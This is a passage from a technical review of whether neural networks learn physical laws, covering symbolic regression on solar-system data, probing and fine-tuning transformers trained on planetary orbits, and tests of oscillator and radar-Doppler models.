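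Even the relative masses are hard to determine for bodies that barely affect the others. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so it affects only the motion of other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid hardly move their neighbours. Lemos and colleagues found that the mass errors were largest for bodies like these. The correlation between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass was −0.64 on logarithmic scales, and −0.87 after refitting. It would be unfair to mark an extraction method down for missing known masses that its training data hardly constrain.

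### Where the law came from

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could rediscover the law only with built-in assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Under these assumptions, forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, and each force depends only on the displacement and one number per body. Spherical symmetry also means the force has to point along the line between the two bodies. The only thing left to learn is how its size depends on the two masses and the distance.

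The logarithmic scales make this easier as well. The network takes in the logarithms of the masses and the distance, and Newton's law then becomes

log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

This is a weighted sum, about the simplest function a network can learn. A force proportional to 1/r or 1/r³ would be just as simple on this scale, so the network still had to learn the −2 and the equal weights for the two masses from the data.

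The law could owe its form to the data, the neural network, the built-in physics or the search's preference for short formulas. Different controls would separate these sources, and researchers have run only some of them:

| Possible source | Control | Simulated particles | Solar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Use the same method on another force law | Run; the formula changed with the law | None reported |
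| Neural network | Search for a formula directly in the data | Run; no useful formula | Not run; considered impractical |
| Built-in physics | Remove the assumptions one by one | Partly run; no law recovered from unrestricted messages | None reported |
| Preference for short formulas | Compare rival formulas on new data | None reported for the force laws | Run; no rival beat Newton's law |

The simulations provide the best evidence that the recovered formula depends on the training data. With the same kind of network and the same search, Cranmer and colleagues got a spring formula from springs and a 1/r formula from a 1/r force. When the force was zero at distances below 2, the formula included a condition that switched the force on at 2. The method therefore does not return an inverse-square law regardless of the data. However, the solar-system network has more physics built in, so it needs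 its own test. An easy one would be to train it on a simulated solar system with a 1/r³ force.

To test whether the neural network is necessary, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the simulated accelerations, a kind of comparison that a NeurIPS meta-review had requested. For a system of six bodies, the search returned a meaningless formula that fit poorly. They attribute the failure to the number of combinations. If the formula for each pair of bodies and the formula that uses the sum of the pairwise results each require a search through a billion candidates, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. With a trained network, one can search for each formula separately, which means searching only two billion candidates in total.

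This control was harder than it needed to be, because the formula that Cranmer and colleagues print uses the raw coordinates of individual particles, whereas the search on messages used displacements and distances. A closer comparison would keep the sum over pairs and the laws of motion, replace the neural network with a simple expression such as G · M₁ᵃM₂ᵇrᶜ, and fit a, b, c and the masses to the accelerations. If the fit gave exponents of 1, 1 and −2, the neural network would not have been essential. The final step of the solar-system study is close to this experiment. It replaces the network with Newton's formula and fits the masses, but the exponents are already fixed.

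The simulations also show that the second and third laws don't always have to be built in. Cranmer and colleagues left both the message function and the node function free and still recovered the inverse-square law from networks with compact messages. But they supplied the masses. When the masses are unknown, the network needs a constraint like the third law so that the numbers it learns can be interpreted as masses.

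The preference for short formulas made the result more accurate as well as readable. In the solar system, as with dark matter, the formula made better predictions than the network it came from, because the network had learned an approximation to Newton's law and the search removed its errors. This helps when the true law is short. If a network had also learned a small but real correction, such as the effect of relativity on Mercury's orbit, the search might have removed that too.

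### Mars without a graph network

*Celestial Machine Learning* (Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues, 2023) applied symbolic regression directly to data on Mars to try to find Kepler's first law, that a planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This law describes the shape of an orbit and does not involve force. The paper used AI Feynman, a program that looks for properties such as symmetry and uses them to split a problem into simpler ones. The program tests for these properties with a neural network, but that network is not trained to simulate orbits.

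The data were positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth in 1601 and 1602, again from Horizons. AI Feynman had to express the distance r between Mars and the Sun using coordinates centred on the Earth, the Sun or Mars. One of its Sun-centred formulas was

r = √(x² + 1.178y²)

By Pythagoras, r = √(x² + y² + z²) wherever Mars is. Its orbit lies in a tilted plane where z is roughly a fixed fraction of y, which would explain the extra 0.178 in the formula. The formula would therefore hold for an orbit of any shape in that plane, so Khoo and colleagues' comparison of it to the equation of the ellipse is unconvincing. Sun-centred coordinates also have an unfair advantage, because r is by definition the distance of Mars from the centre of that system. This makes the number of Sun-centred formulas among the best results unconvincing as a sign that the program found the advantage of putting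 the Sun at the centre, which is how Khoo and colleagues interpret it.

In a second experiment, the program received Earth-centred coordinates projected onto fewer dimensions, and none of its formulas matched the ellipse. An earlier study did better with Kepler's own tables, but these already place the Sun at the centre and the orbit in a plane. Those coordinates gave the program much of the help that a graph network's structure provides.

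The Mars results do not show that a graph network is necessary for finding the law of gravitation. The two studies looked for different laws with different search programs, and one used two years of data on a single planet while the other used 30 years of data on 31 bodies. A proper comparison would run both methods on the same accelerations to find a formula for the force.

### Formulas for parts of other networks

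Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, repeated the particle experiments with a new method that keeps messages small by removing components during training. The method doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions in advance. They recovered the correct formula for all four forces they tested: the force between charges, the spring force, and repulsive forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r².

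Other researchers have extended the approach to quantities that vary across space. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies simulations that divide a region into cells and update each cell from its neighbours. Symbolic regression on the two parts of a trained graph network recovered the exact update rule. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two components, which greatly narrows the search for a formula. Both times, the researchers again designed the network so that one part corresponded to the interaction they wanted to describe.

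Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was among the candidates, but a longer one scored better. They conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes systematic errors, which the longer formulas describe. In the solar system, the search had discarded the network's errors, while here it included them in the formula. The extra terms are easy to spot in arithmetic because the correct formula is known, but with an unknown law, a researcher would have to decide whether an extra term was a discovery or a flaw in the network.

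Tan and colleagues warn that a network without a suitable structure may spread a single function over several components, so the formula for any one component means little. Researchers can instead fit formulas to the network's predictions, as Vafa and colleagues did with the forces predicted by a transformer trained on planetary orbits.

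## Planetary orbits: whether a transformer learned Newton's law

The graph network in the solar-system study had Newton's second and third laws built in. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer would learn the law of gravitation from planetary positions alone. They compare the task to the step from Kepler's ellipses, which predicted planets' positions, to Newton's law of gravitation, which explained the ellipses and much else. A network may predict orbits well without having learned Newton's law.

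They concluded that their network had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Two later studies of nearly the same problem challenge this in different ways. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that such a network does learn the physics, but that the test destroys what it learned. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) agree that the network had not learned the law, but attribute this to the way it received its data and report that a transformer with a different design does compute forces.

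### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars have between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and no planet has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. For each system, the network receives a list of positions, recorded every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. Because the planets are so light, the simulation leaves out their pull on each other, so each planet stays on the same ellipse.

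The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats coordinates like words in a text. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins, covering 50 astronomical units (AU) on either side of the star. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The network predicts which bin comes next, and on new solar systems its predictions have an r² above 0.9999.

This score is less impressive than it looks, because planets often move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, simply repeating the last position would already score about 0.998. Still, the network clearly learned a lot about how planets move, since its squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that simple rule's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps of running on its own predictions.

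### Similar states instead of equal ones

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to boards and checked whether identical boards got the same answer (R-IB and D-IB). Two planets are practically never in exactly the same state, so the orbit version uses degrees of similarity.

A planet's state consists of six numbers: its mass, the star's mass, and two coordinates each for its relative position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues took a weighted sum of these numbers with random weights, used it to label 100 examples, fine-tuned the network on them and recorded its answers for other inputs. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. For any two inputs x and x′, they could then calculate

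predictability = −average of (answer for x − answer for x′)²

They averaged over the fine-tuned copies. The general definition also allows a transformation of one answer before the comparison, but they used none for orbits. They did the same calculation for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly and fits the same labels. If the network generalises according to the state, its measure of similarity between two inputs should match the oracle's, and a graph of the network's values against the oracle's would follow a 45-degree line.

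Suppose the state is only a planet's speed, and three planets have speeds of 10, 11 and 30. One set of labels multiplies speed by 1 and another by −2, so the oracle outputs 10, 11 and 30 for the first set and −20, −22 and −60 for the second. The average squared difference is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 between the first two planets and (400 + 1,600) / 2 = 1,000 between the first and the third. A network that sorts planets by something other than speed could easily put the first and the third closest together.

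The transformer's results were far from the line. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The continuous test has a weakness: how similar two planets' states are depends on which numbers describe them. The Othello version avoids this because whether two boards are equal doesn't depend on how they are described. One could give the same information about a planet as the size, shape and direction of its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and the two masses. A weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of these quantities, so a network that codes orbits as ellipses might generalise badly from 100 examples even though it has the whole state. The same problem arose when researchers probed OthelloGPT for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". Repeating the test with weighted sums of the ellipse quantities would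 show whether it matters here.

### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict the force on each planet. They fine-tuned it on our solar system, giving it the true forces at 1% of the observations. Many of its predictions for the other observations had the wrong size or direction.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each and two labelled observations from each of 1,000 test systems. They then drew 1,000 predictions for the test systems at random and ran PySR on them, the symbolic regression program from the solar-system study. The program received the true planet mass m₁, star mass m₂ and distance r. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂ / r². Five draws produced five formulas, including these:

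F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

If the masses are in units of the Sun's mass, m₁ is never above 0.001, so the first of these formulas gives 0.54 for every planet.

For comparison, another oracle predicted each force from the labelled forces at the two observations with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law in all five samples, so the labelled data and the search program were good enough to find the law.

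Vafa and colleagues describe the five formulas as different laws for different samples. But all five samples were drawn at random from the same test systems, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits these predictions well, so each search returned whichever formula happened to suit its 1,000 points. The results still count against the claim that the fine-tuned network follows Newton's law, but they aren't evidence that it has several laws.

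The oracle also had an unfair advantage, because it was given the planet's mass. As in the solar-system study, a planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, and in this simulation the planets don't pull on each other. The positions therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, but the force is proportional to it, and masses vary by a factor of 10,000. The network could infer the missing factor from the two labels for each test system, but it would have to memorise it separately for 1,000 systems. Acceleration would have been a fairer target, because a physicist who saw only the positions could work out a new planet's acceleration but not the force on it.

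A further experiment suggests that the hidden mass is not the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals both masses. Its inductive bias was still poor, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ / eʳ.

The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that these values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. The masses stay the same within one system, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its star. Most of the predictions were poor, so a network can evidently fail to apply a law to unlabelled numbers even when the law appears many times in its training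 text.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the network, so a test on the fine-tuned network may not measure what the original had learned. They studied a transformer of the same size, also trained on 10 million orbits. They froze its weights and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. They compared this probe with several alternatives on systems outside the training range:

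| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

For Jupiter, the fully fine-tuned network predicted a force that had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so it mostly pointed away from the Sun. The probe on the frozen network did well for most planets, but its correlation was about 0.4 for Venus, and it got the size of the force on Uranus wrong by about 70%.

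Fine-tuning changed the weights by about 10% in the network's deeper layers and by less than 2% in the early ones. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation between any single neuron and the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same. A drop of 0.15 is too small to support the claim by Internò and colleagues that this was erasure and that the fine-tuned network could no longer express the correct law.

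They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass. A network can fit such similar examples with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. This objection applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not to the five formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses. Yet Internò and colleagues present one of these five as the formula that fine-tuning produces and contrast it with their own.

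The correlation of 0.05 may also exaggerate the damage in the original study. The experiment that produced it used a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 for the solar-system test and settled on 0.0002. Steps five times as large could easily do more harm.

Internò and colleagues chose the best layer using the same systems on which they report the result, so the score of 0.91 may be slightly too high. The raw-input probe shows that the force is not a simple weighted sum of the coordinates, but they do not report a probe on an untrained network, the control used for Othello.

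### An inverse square and a sine

Internò and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the probe's output. The best formula was

F ≈ 0.1 / r² + sin(…)

They call the first term, which is inverse-square, the recovered law and the sine term residual noise. This is generous, because the sine may account for most of the formula over most of the solar system. It can be as large as 1, while the first term is 0.1 at the Earth's distance from the Sun and below 0.004 at Jupiter's. The first term also contains neither of the two masses.

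A simpler candidate on their list is F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16). It gives a force of 0.46 at 1 AU and 0.79 at 10 AU, so gravity would become stronger with distance. Scaling may be the cause. For the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1. The scaled force on a planet in a nearly circular orbit is then close to 1 at any distance from its star. If Internò and colleagues trained their probe on forces scaled like this, no formula in r and the two masses could have been right.

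The researchers trained the probe on the true force, so the experiment can show that force is readable from the network, but not that someone who didn't already know about the force would have found it. Symbolic regression doesn't remove this problem, because it only fits a formula to the output of a probe already trained to predict the force.

### When fine-tuning makes a network look better

In the orbit study, fine-tuning may have concealed knowledge that the network had. Internò and colleagues found the opposite error in a test using a simulated supernova. They tried to read the total internal energy of a gas, roughly its heat, from the activations of networks trained to predict the gas's next state.

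None of the networks predicted the supernova well. Their error in new conditions was at least 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the best network on a simulated red supergiant star. The linear probe's estimates of the energy were wrong by 140% on average. After the researchers fine-tuned a whole network to predict the energy, this error fell to 18%. The network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning, so the 18% error alone would give the false impression that it had already understood the explosion.

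A linear probe can fail for another reason. Internò and colleagues derive a limit on its error, which in simplified form is

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² × (spread of the states)

Here ε is the network's prediction error, K measures how strongly the target curves as the state changes, and the C's are constants. The limit may be high because the network predicts badly (large ε) or because the target is hard to approximate with a linear function (large K). The supernova's energy comes from a complicated lookup table, so K is probably large. But a nonlinear probe also failed, with an error of 125%. This failure and the poor predictions make it likely that the networks had not learned the dynamics.

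The positive results on gases are weaker than they appear. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe and symbolic regression gave an energy of 1.48P, where P is the pressure, close to the true value of 1.5P. But the network receives the pressure as an input, so it can pass the pressure along without learning any physics.

The probe on the raw inputs should have exposed this, but its correlation with the true energy was only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the probe on the network. This is probably because the raw-input probe had a separate weight for each of more than 65,000 input numbers, while the probe on the network used the same few weights everywhere in the gas. A raw-input probe with shared weights could add up 1.5P over all places and be almost exactly right.

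For the red supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density of the gas and v is its speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues accept the second term as a correction because it has the units of energy per volume. But it resembles the kinetic energy term ½ρv², which is not part of internal energy. Matching units show only that a term could belong in a formula, so this one may be an error in the network or the probe. The same question arose with the formulas that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer found for a language model's arithmetic, which were longer than the known correct answer.

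### Bins, noise and a short memory

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a problem in how it represents its input. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own list of 768 numbers, which starts out random. Before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

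The network learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. A linear probe from the numbers representing a bin to its true coordinate reached an r² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues call this inaccuracy a deal breaker, because a network can't compute the force without knowing a planet's distance from its star. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe examined only the input numbers, and later layers may work out positions more accurately. They must do so in some form, since the network's predictions are far better than such inaccurate positions would allow.

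To study the problem on a smaller scale, Liu and colleagues trained little transformers on simple waves. Over a limited range, the error of the map followed

1 − r² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. With ten times as many bins, a network needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. But for 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens of the original study, the formula predicts a practically perfect map, which is not what the researchers found. In their own larger experiments, the benefit of more data also levelled off.

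The bins also make gravity harder to detect. Gravity makes a planet's successive positions depart from steady motion in a straight line. Across three weekly positions, this departure is about 0.0145 AU for the Earth, roughly the width of one bin, and 27 times smaller for Jupiter. A network can therefore hardly detect the pull on a distant planet from a few positions and has to use a long stretch of the orbit.

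Liu and colleagues removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up when the network runs on its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

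The network still didn't represent the force accurately. This changed when they shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's position and velocity determine its future path around a given star, and two successive positions are enough to work out both. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and probed each one for the force and for the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. The scores are the r² of the best layer:

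| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. The scores change gradually between these extremes. The Keplerian networks predict orbits more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

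Liu and colleagues suggest that only a network with the underlying mechanism can cope with situations far outside its training data. Their own Newtonian network would be a poor example. All its training orbits are around stars of the same mass, so the strength of gravity is built into its weights. It sees only two positions, which aren't enough to infer a star's mass, so it would mispredict orbits around a heavier star. The curve-fitting network has a longer context and could in principle detect that the planet moves faster, so it might do better, as with the falling ball on the Moon. A context of two would also fail on the data of the original study, in which the stars have many different masses, because estimating a star's pull takes at least three positions.

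### Force in a network that fits ellipses

The Keplerian network shows no sign of computing its predictions from forces, but a probe can still read the force from it with an r² of about 0.9. As with the falling ball's velocity, a weighted sum of positions is enough. Acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its horizontal coordinate is 0.98007 before it reaches the rightmost point of the circle, 1 at that point and 0.98007 afterwards. The formula gives

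(0.98007 − 2 × 1 + 0.98007) / 0.2² ≈ −0.997

The true acceleration is −1, towards the star. The result is equally accurate whether the network found the next position by using gravity, continuing an ellipse or looking the orbit up in a table. The approximation gets worse on long, narrow ellipses, where a planet can swing around its star within a single step. This may be one reason why the score was no higher than 0.9.

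Any network that predicts positions well and retains the last two positions is therefore likely to pass a probe for acceleration. In Liu and colleagues' data, force and acceleration differ only by a constant factor, so a probe for force will succeed too. Only the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.999 is evidence about how the network works. Even the higher score doesn't show that the network uses the force, because Liu and colleagues report no interventions.

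This undermines the main result of Internò and colleagues. Their transformer had a long context, so one would expect it to be Keplerian and the force to be readable anyway. Their probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an r² of at most 0.83, somewhat below the score of the known curve-fitter. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the probe was tested outside the training range and on more varied data. But 0.91 is about what one would expect from a network that predicts orbits well without using Newton's law.

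A perfect formula from the probe would not have shown that the transformer had learned Newton's law either. Planets on Keplerian ellipses accelerate towards their star in inverse proportion to the square of the distance, so accelerations calculated from accurate orbits will obey Newton's law whether or not the network uses it to predict the orbits.

It isn't clear that the network should have learned about force. In the original simulation, every planet follows an exact ellipse at a speed fixed by Kepler's laws and the mass of the star. Newton's law and Kepler's laws make different predictions only when planets disturb each other or something else interferes, and the simulation left out such disturbances. A network that learned the ellipses and the timing would therefore describe all of its training data correctly. The researchers judged the network against Newton's law, which also describes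 the data correctly, and which they preferred because it explains more elsewhere.

### No knowledge or a bad instrument

The orbit studies show that, even for one of the best-known laws in physics, it is hard to tell whether a failed extraction means that the network lacks the law or that the method is flawed. Vafa and colleagues checked part of their method with the oracle, which showed that the labels and the search program could lead to Newton's law. But nobody fine-tuned the oracle, so this check couldn't show whether fine-tuning destroys knowledge.

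The most direct check would be to use the method on a network known to represent the force. Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network is a good candidate. One could fine-tune it to predict forces from a few labels, as Vafa and colleagues did, and run symbolic regression on the results. If this did not recover Newton's law, we could infer little from the original failure about what the transformer had learned. Recovering the law would make the original failure much better evidence that the transformer lacked it.

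The opposite check would use a network that certainly lacks the law, such as an untrained one. If fine-tuning it works as well as fine-tuning a trained network, the answer is coming from the fine-tuning, as it apparently did with the supernova. It would also help to test whether the fine-tuned network can still predict orbits. If it can't, its answers are no longer good evidence of what it had learned before fine-tuning.

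To test whether a frozen network uses the force, researchers would have to intervene and measure the size of the effect, as with the falling ball. If they make the acceleration appear 0.1 higher and the time step is 0.2, the next position predicted by a network that works with forces should shift by about 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Another test would give the planet a sudden push mid-orbit. A Newtonian network that uses only the last few positions should recover once all of those positions come from after the push, while a network that fits one ellipse to the whole history would be fitting it to positions from two different orbits.

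In *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf generalise from the failure that Vafa and colleagues reported. They argue that interpretability research interprets "the model, not the world", and that if training does not lead a network to organise what it learns around the real mechanisms, no method can extract them afterwards. They cite a similar problem in biology, where networks trained on single-cell data seem to reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. They therefore want to build networks out of reusable mechanisms from the start, and say that testing such networks will require tasks in which the mechanisms are already well understood.

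Their warning is justified, since even a perfect account of a Keplerian network would not mention gravity. But readers would still learn something about the world from it, namely that planets move on ellipses, which astronomers before Kepler did not know. Posner and colleagues also take the orbit study as evidence that the network lacked the mechanism, but the later studies dispute or qualify that conclusion.

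The work of Liu and colleagues supports the view that a network's design influences which law it learns. But they chose a context length of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. A researcher who did not know the law would probably have chosen the long context, which gave the best predictions but led the network to fit ellipses instead of learning Newton's law.

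## Oscillators and radar: whether a network uses the law it encodes

The Keplerian network of Liu and colleagues fits ellipses, yet a probe could still read the gravitational force from it. Finding a quantity inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses it. More direct tests of use have relied on two simpler laws, one describing oscillation and the other relating a moving body's speed to the frequency of its radar echo.

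### Three ways to compute an oscillation

In a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, the pull towards the resting point is proportional to the distance from it. With friction, the equation of motion is

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

Here x is the position, ẋ the velocity and ẍ the acceleration. The constant ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates, and γ sets how quickly friction slows it down.

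Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on series of up to 65 positions and velocities to predict the next position and velocity at each point. Every series had its own ω₀ and time step Δt, so a network had to infer from the earlier points how the system moves.

In the main experiments there was no friction (γ = 0). A physicist can then compute the next position x′ exactly from the current position x and velocity v:

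x′ = x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v / ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

Another textbook method, the Taylor expansion, adds up the effects of velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change, and stops after a few terms:

x′ ≈ x + vΔt − ½ω₀²xΔt² − ⅙ω₀²vΔt³

For a mass that starts at rest at x = 1, with ω₀ = 1, the exact method gives a position of 0.878 after a time step of 0.5, and the approximation gives 0.875. For a time step of 3, the exact method gives −0.99 and the approximation gives −3.5.

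Similar formulas give the next velocity. The exact method, called the matrix exponential method, therefore multiplies position and velocity by a 2 × 2 table of numbers, e^(AΔt), where A is the table of coefficients in the equation of motion. The third candidate, the linear multistep method, combines the rates of change at several earlier points.

Each method needs an intermediate, a quantity that is in neither the input nor the output. The matrix exponential method needs e^(AΔt), the Taylor expansion needs powers of AΔt such as (AΔt)³, and the multistep method needs AΔt. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for these three kinds of matrices in the networks.

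The researchers first worked out their tests on an easier task, y = wx. Suppose a network has seen that x = 2 gives y = 6 and must predict y for x = 4. It can compute w = 6 / 2 = 3 and then 3 × 4 = 12. But it can also compute 4 / 2 = 2 and then 2 × 6 = 12, without computing w. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the network encodes w. Larger networks usually encoded it. But when the researchers edited the activations to make w equal 0.5, the output changed as intended in only 4 of 25 networks, and partly in another 5.

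The results for the oscillator favour the matrix exponential on every test:

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the intermediate (r², best network) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding quality and the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of variation in activations that the intermediate explains (best network) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
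| Networks that still beat guessing after the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the third test, Kantamneni and colleagues reversed the probe and predicted the activations from the intermediate. For the fourth, they replaced the network's activations at one point with this prediction, which removed any information that the intermediate didn't contain. The "guessing" baseline always predicts the average, so it is easy to beat. But they also changed Δt inside the intermediate and checked whether the network then predicted the motion for the new time step. This also worked best with the matrix exponential.

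The other two methods may have scored fairly well because all three intermediates are calculated from ω₀ and Δt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by constructing artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes found the other two intermediates in these activations about as well as in those of the real networks. This is a useful control because it shows how much evidence to expect for a method the network does not use.

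### Methods that were not on the list

The comparison was easier for the matrix exponential than it looks. Time steps could be as long as a full oscillation, and the two rival methods are accurate only for short ones. An exact rival would have been a harder test. For a frictionless oscillator, one can skip the velocity and use the last two positions:

next x = 2cos(ω₀Δt) × current x − previous x

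This method needs only cos(ω₀Δt), which is an entry of e^(AΔt), so a network that used this method could pass all four tests for the matrix exponential.

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a recurrence of this kind for a spring with slight friction, using only a single attention head. Such a head averages the earlier positions with positive weights and multiplies the result by one number, so the two positions in the recurrence must count with the same sign. The head predicted a stiff spring well because both multipliers were negative. It failed on a softer spring, where the multipliers had opposite signs, but two heads together succeeded. A network's design can therefore rule out a method before anyone trains a probe, though this particular limit does not apply to the networks of Kantamneni and colleagues, which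 had further components.

The network may work out ω₀ and Δt and then compute the exponential e^(AΔt), as the method's name suggests. But each step multiplies the state by the same matrix, so a network could also solve for that matrix from two earlier steps, without using the spring equation. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, a 2026 study, reports that other transformers do something like this, combining successive measurements into a state and then estimating what comes next from how states have followed one another in the input.

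One of Kantamneni and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. A network trained only on oscillations that die away could also predict systems with so much friction that they return to rest without oscillating. The formulas for position over time differ between the two cases, but in both the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state. The network may have learned this fact about a large family of systems instead of the law of the oscillator.

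The evidence was much weaker with friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may use a method they had not listed. Tests of known candidates generally have this weakness, since they can show that one listed method fits better than the others even when the right one is missing.

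### A law about radar echoes

When a radar wave bounces off a moving body, its frequency shifts by

f = 2v / λ

where λ is the wavelength and v is the radial velocity, the speed along the line between the body and the radar. This is the Doppler law. At a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, an arm that moves at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by about 40 hertz. Sideways (tangential) motion causes practically no shift.

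*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) used this law to test a transformer that predicts radar echoes from body movements. The transformer takes about one second of positions for 53 markers on a walking person and outputs a spectrum, which is the strength of the echo at each frequency shift. *LAWFUL* is a workshop paper about one small network, with 3.2 million parameters.

The network does not receive the frequency f or the velocity v as a number. It has to get v from changes in position, and the spectrum at each moment contains a range of frequencies because the arms, legs and trunk move at different speeds. However, the average frequency is easy to calculate from the training spectra.

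*What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows why prediction error is not enough. Among the designs it compared, two transformers had errors that differed by only about 4%. But on a test of whether frequency changes in proportion to velocity, where 1 is perfect, one scored 0.97 and the other −1.12. The second could not use attention to compare different moments, which it needed to do to work out velocity.

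### Scaling the velocity

To test for the law, Chen and colleagues made counterfactual inputs, recordings of movements that never happened. They split each marker's movement between two frames into radial and sideways parts and multiplied the radial part by a factor α. If a marker moves 2 centimetres away from the radar and 1 centimetre sideways, α = 0.5 turns this into 1 centimetre away and 1 centimetre sideways. A negative α reverses the radial motion.

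They calculated the average frequency of each predicted spectrum, weighted by power, and measured how strongly it responded to the scaling. This response m(α) is the slope of the new frequencies against the original ones. According to the law it should equal α, so the score is in essence

consistency = 1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σ(α − average α)²

Suppose the factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the network's responses are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the denominator is 0.5, so the consistency is 0.96. The actual network scored 0.988.

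This score tests only whether frequency is proportional to velocity. It compares the network's predictions with its own earlier predictions, so a network that followed f = 3v / λ would also score 1. Proportionality can also arise without the law. In the earlier paper, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.65, although its predicted frequencies were almost uncorrelated with those expected from the movements. Chen and colleagues think this network was nearly linear, so that scaling its input scaled its output.

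The range of α matters because a network may follow a law at some speeds and not at others. The radar can measure radial velocities up to 2.6 metres per second, and the highest body-averaged velocity in the training data was 2.24. Chen and colleagues tested factors from −1.16 to 1.16 because 2.24 × 1.16 ≈ 2.6. The network followed the law closely in this range but not beyond it. They can't tell whether it failed there because of the radar's limit or because it had not seen such speeds in training.

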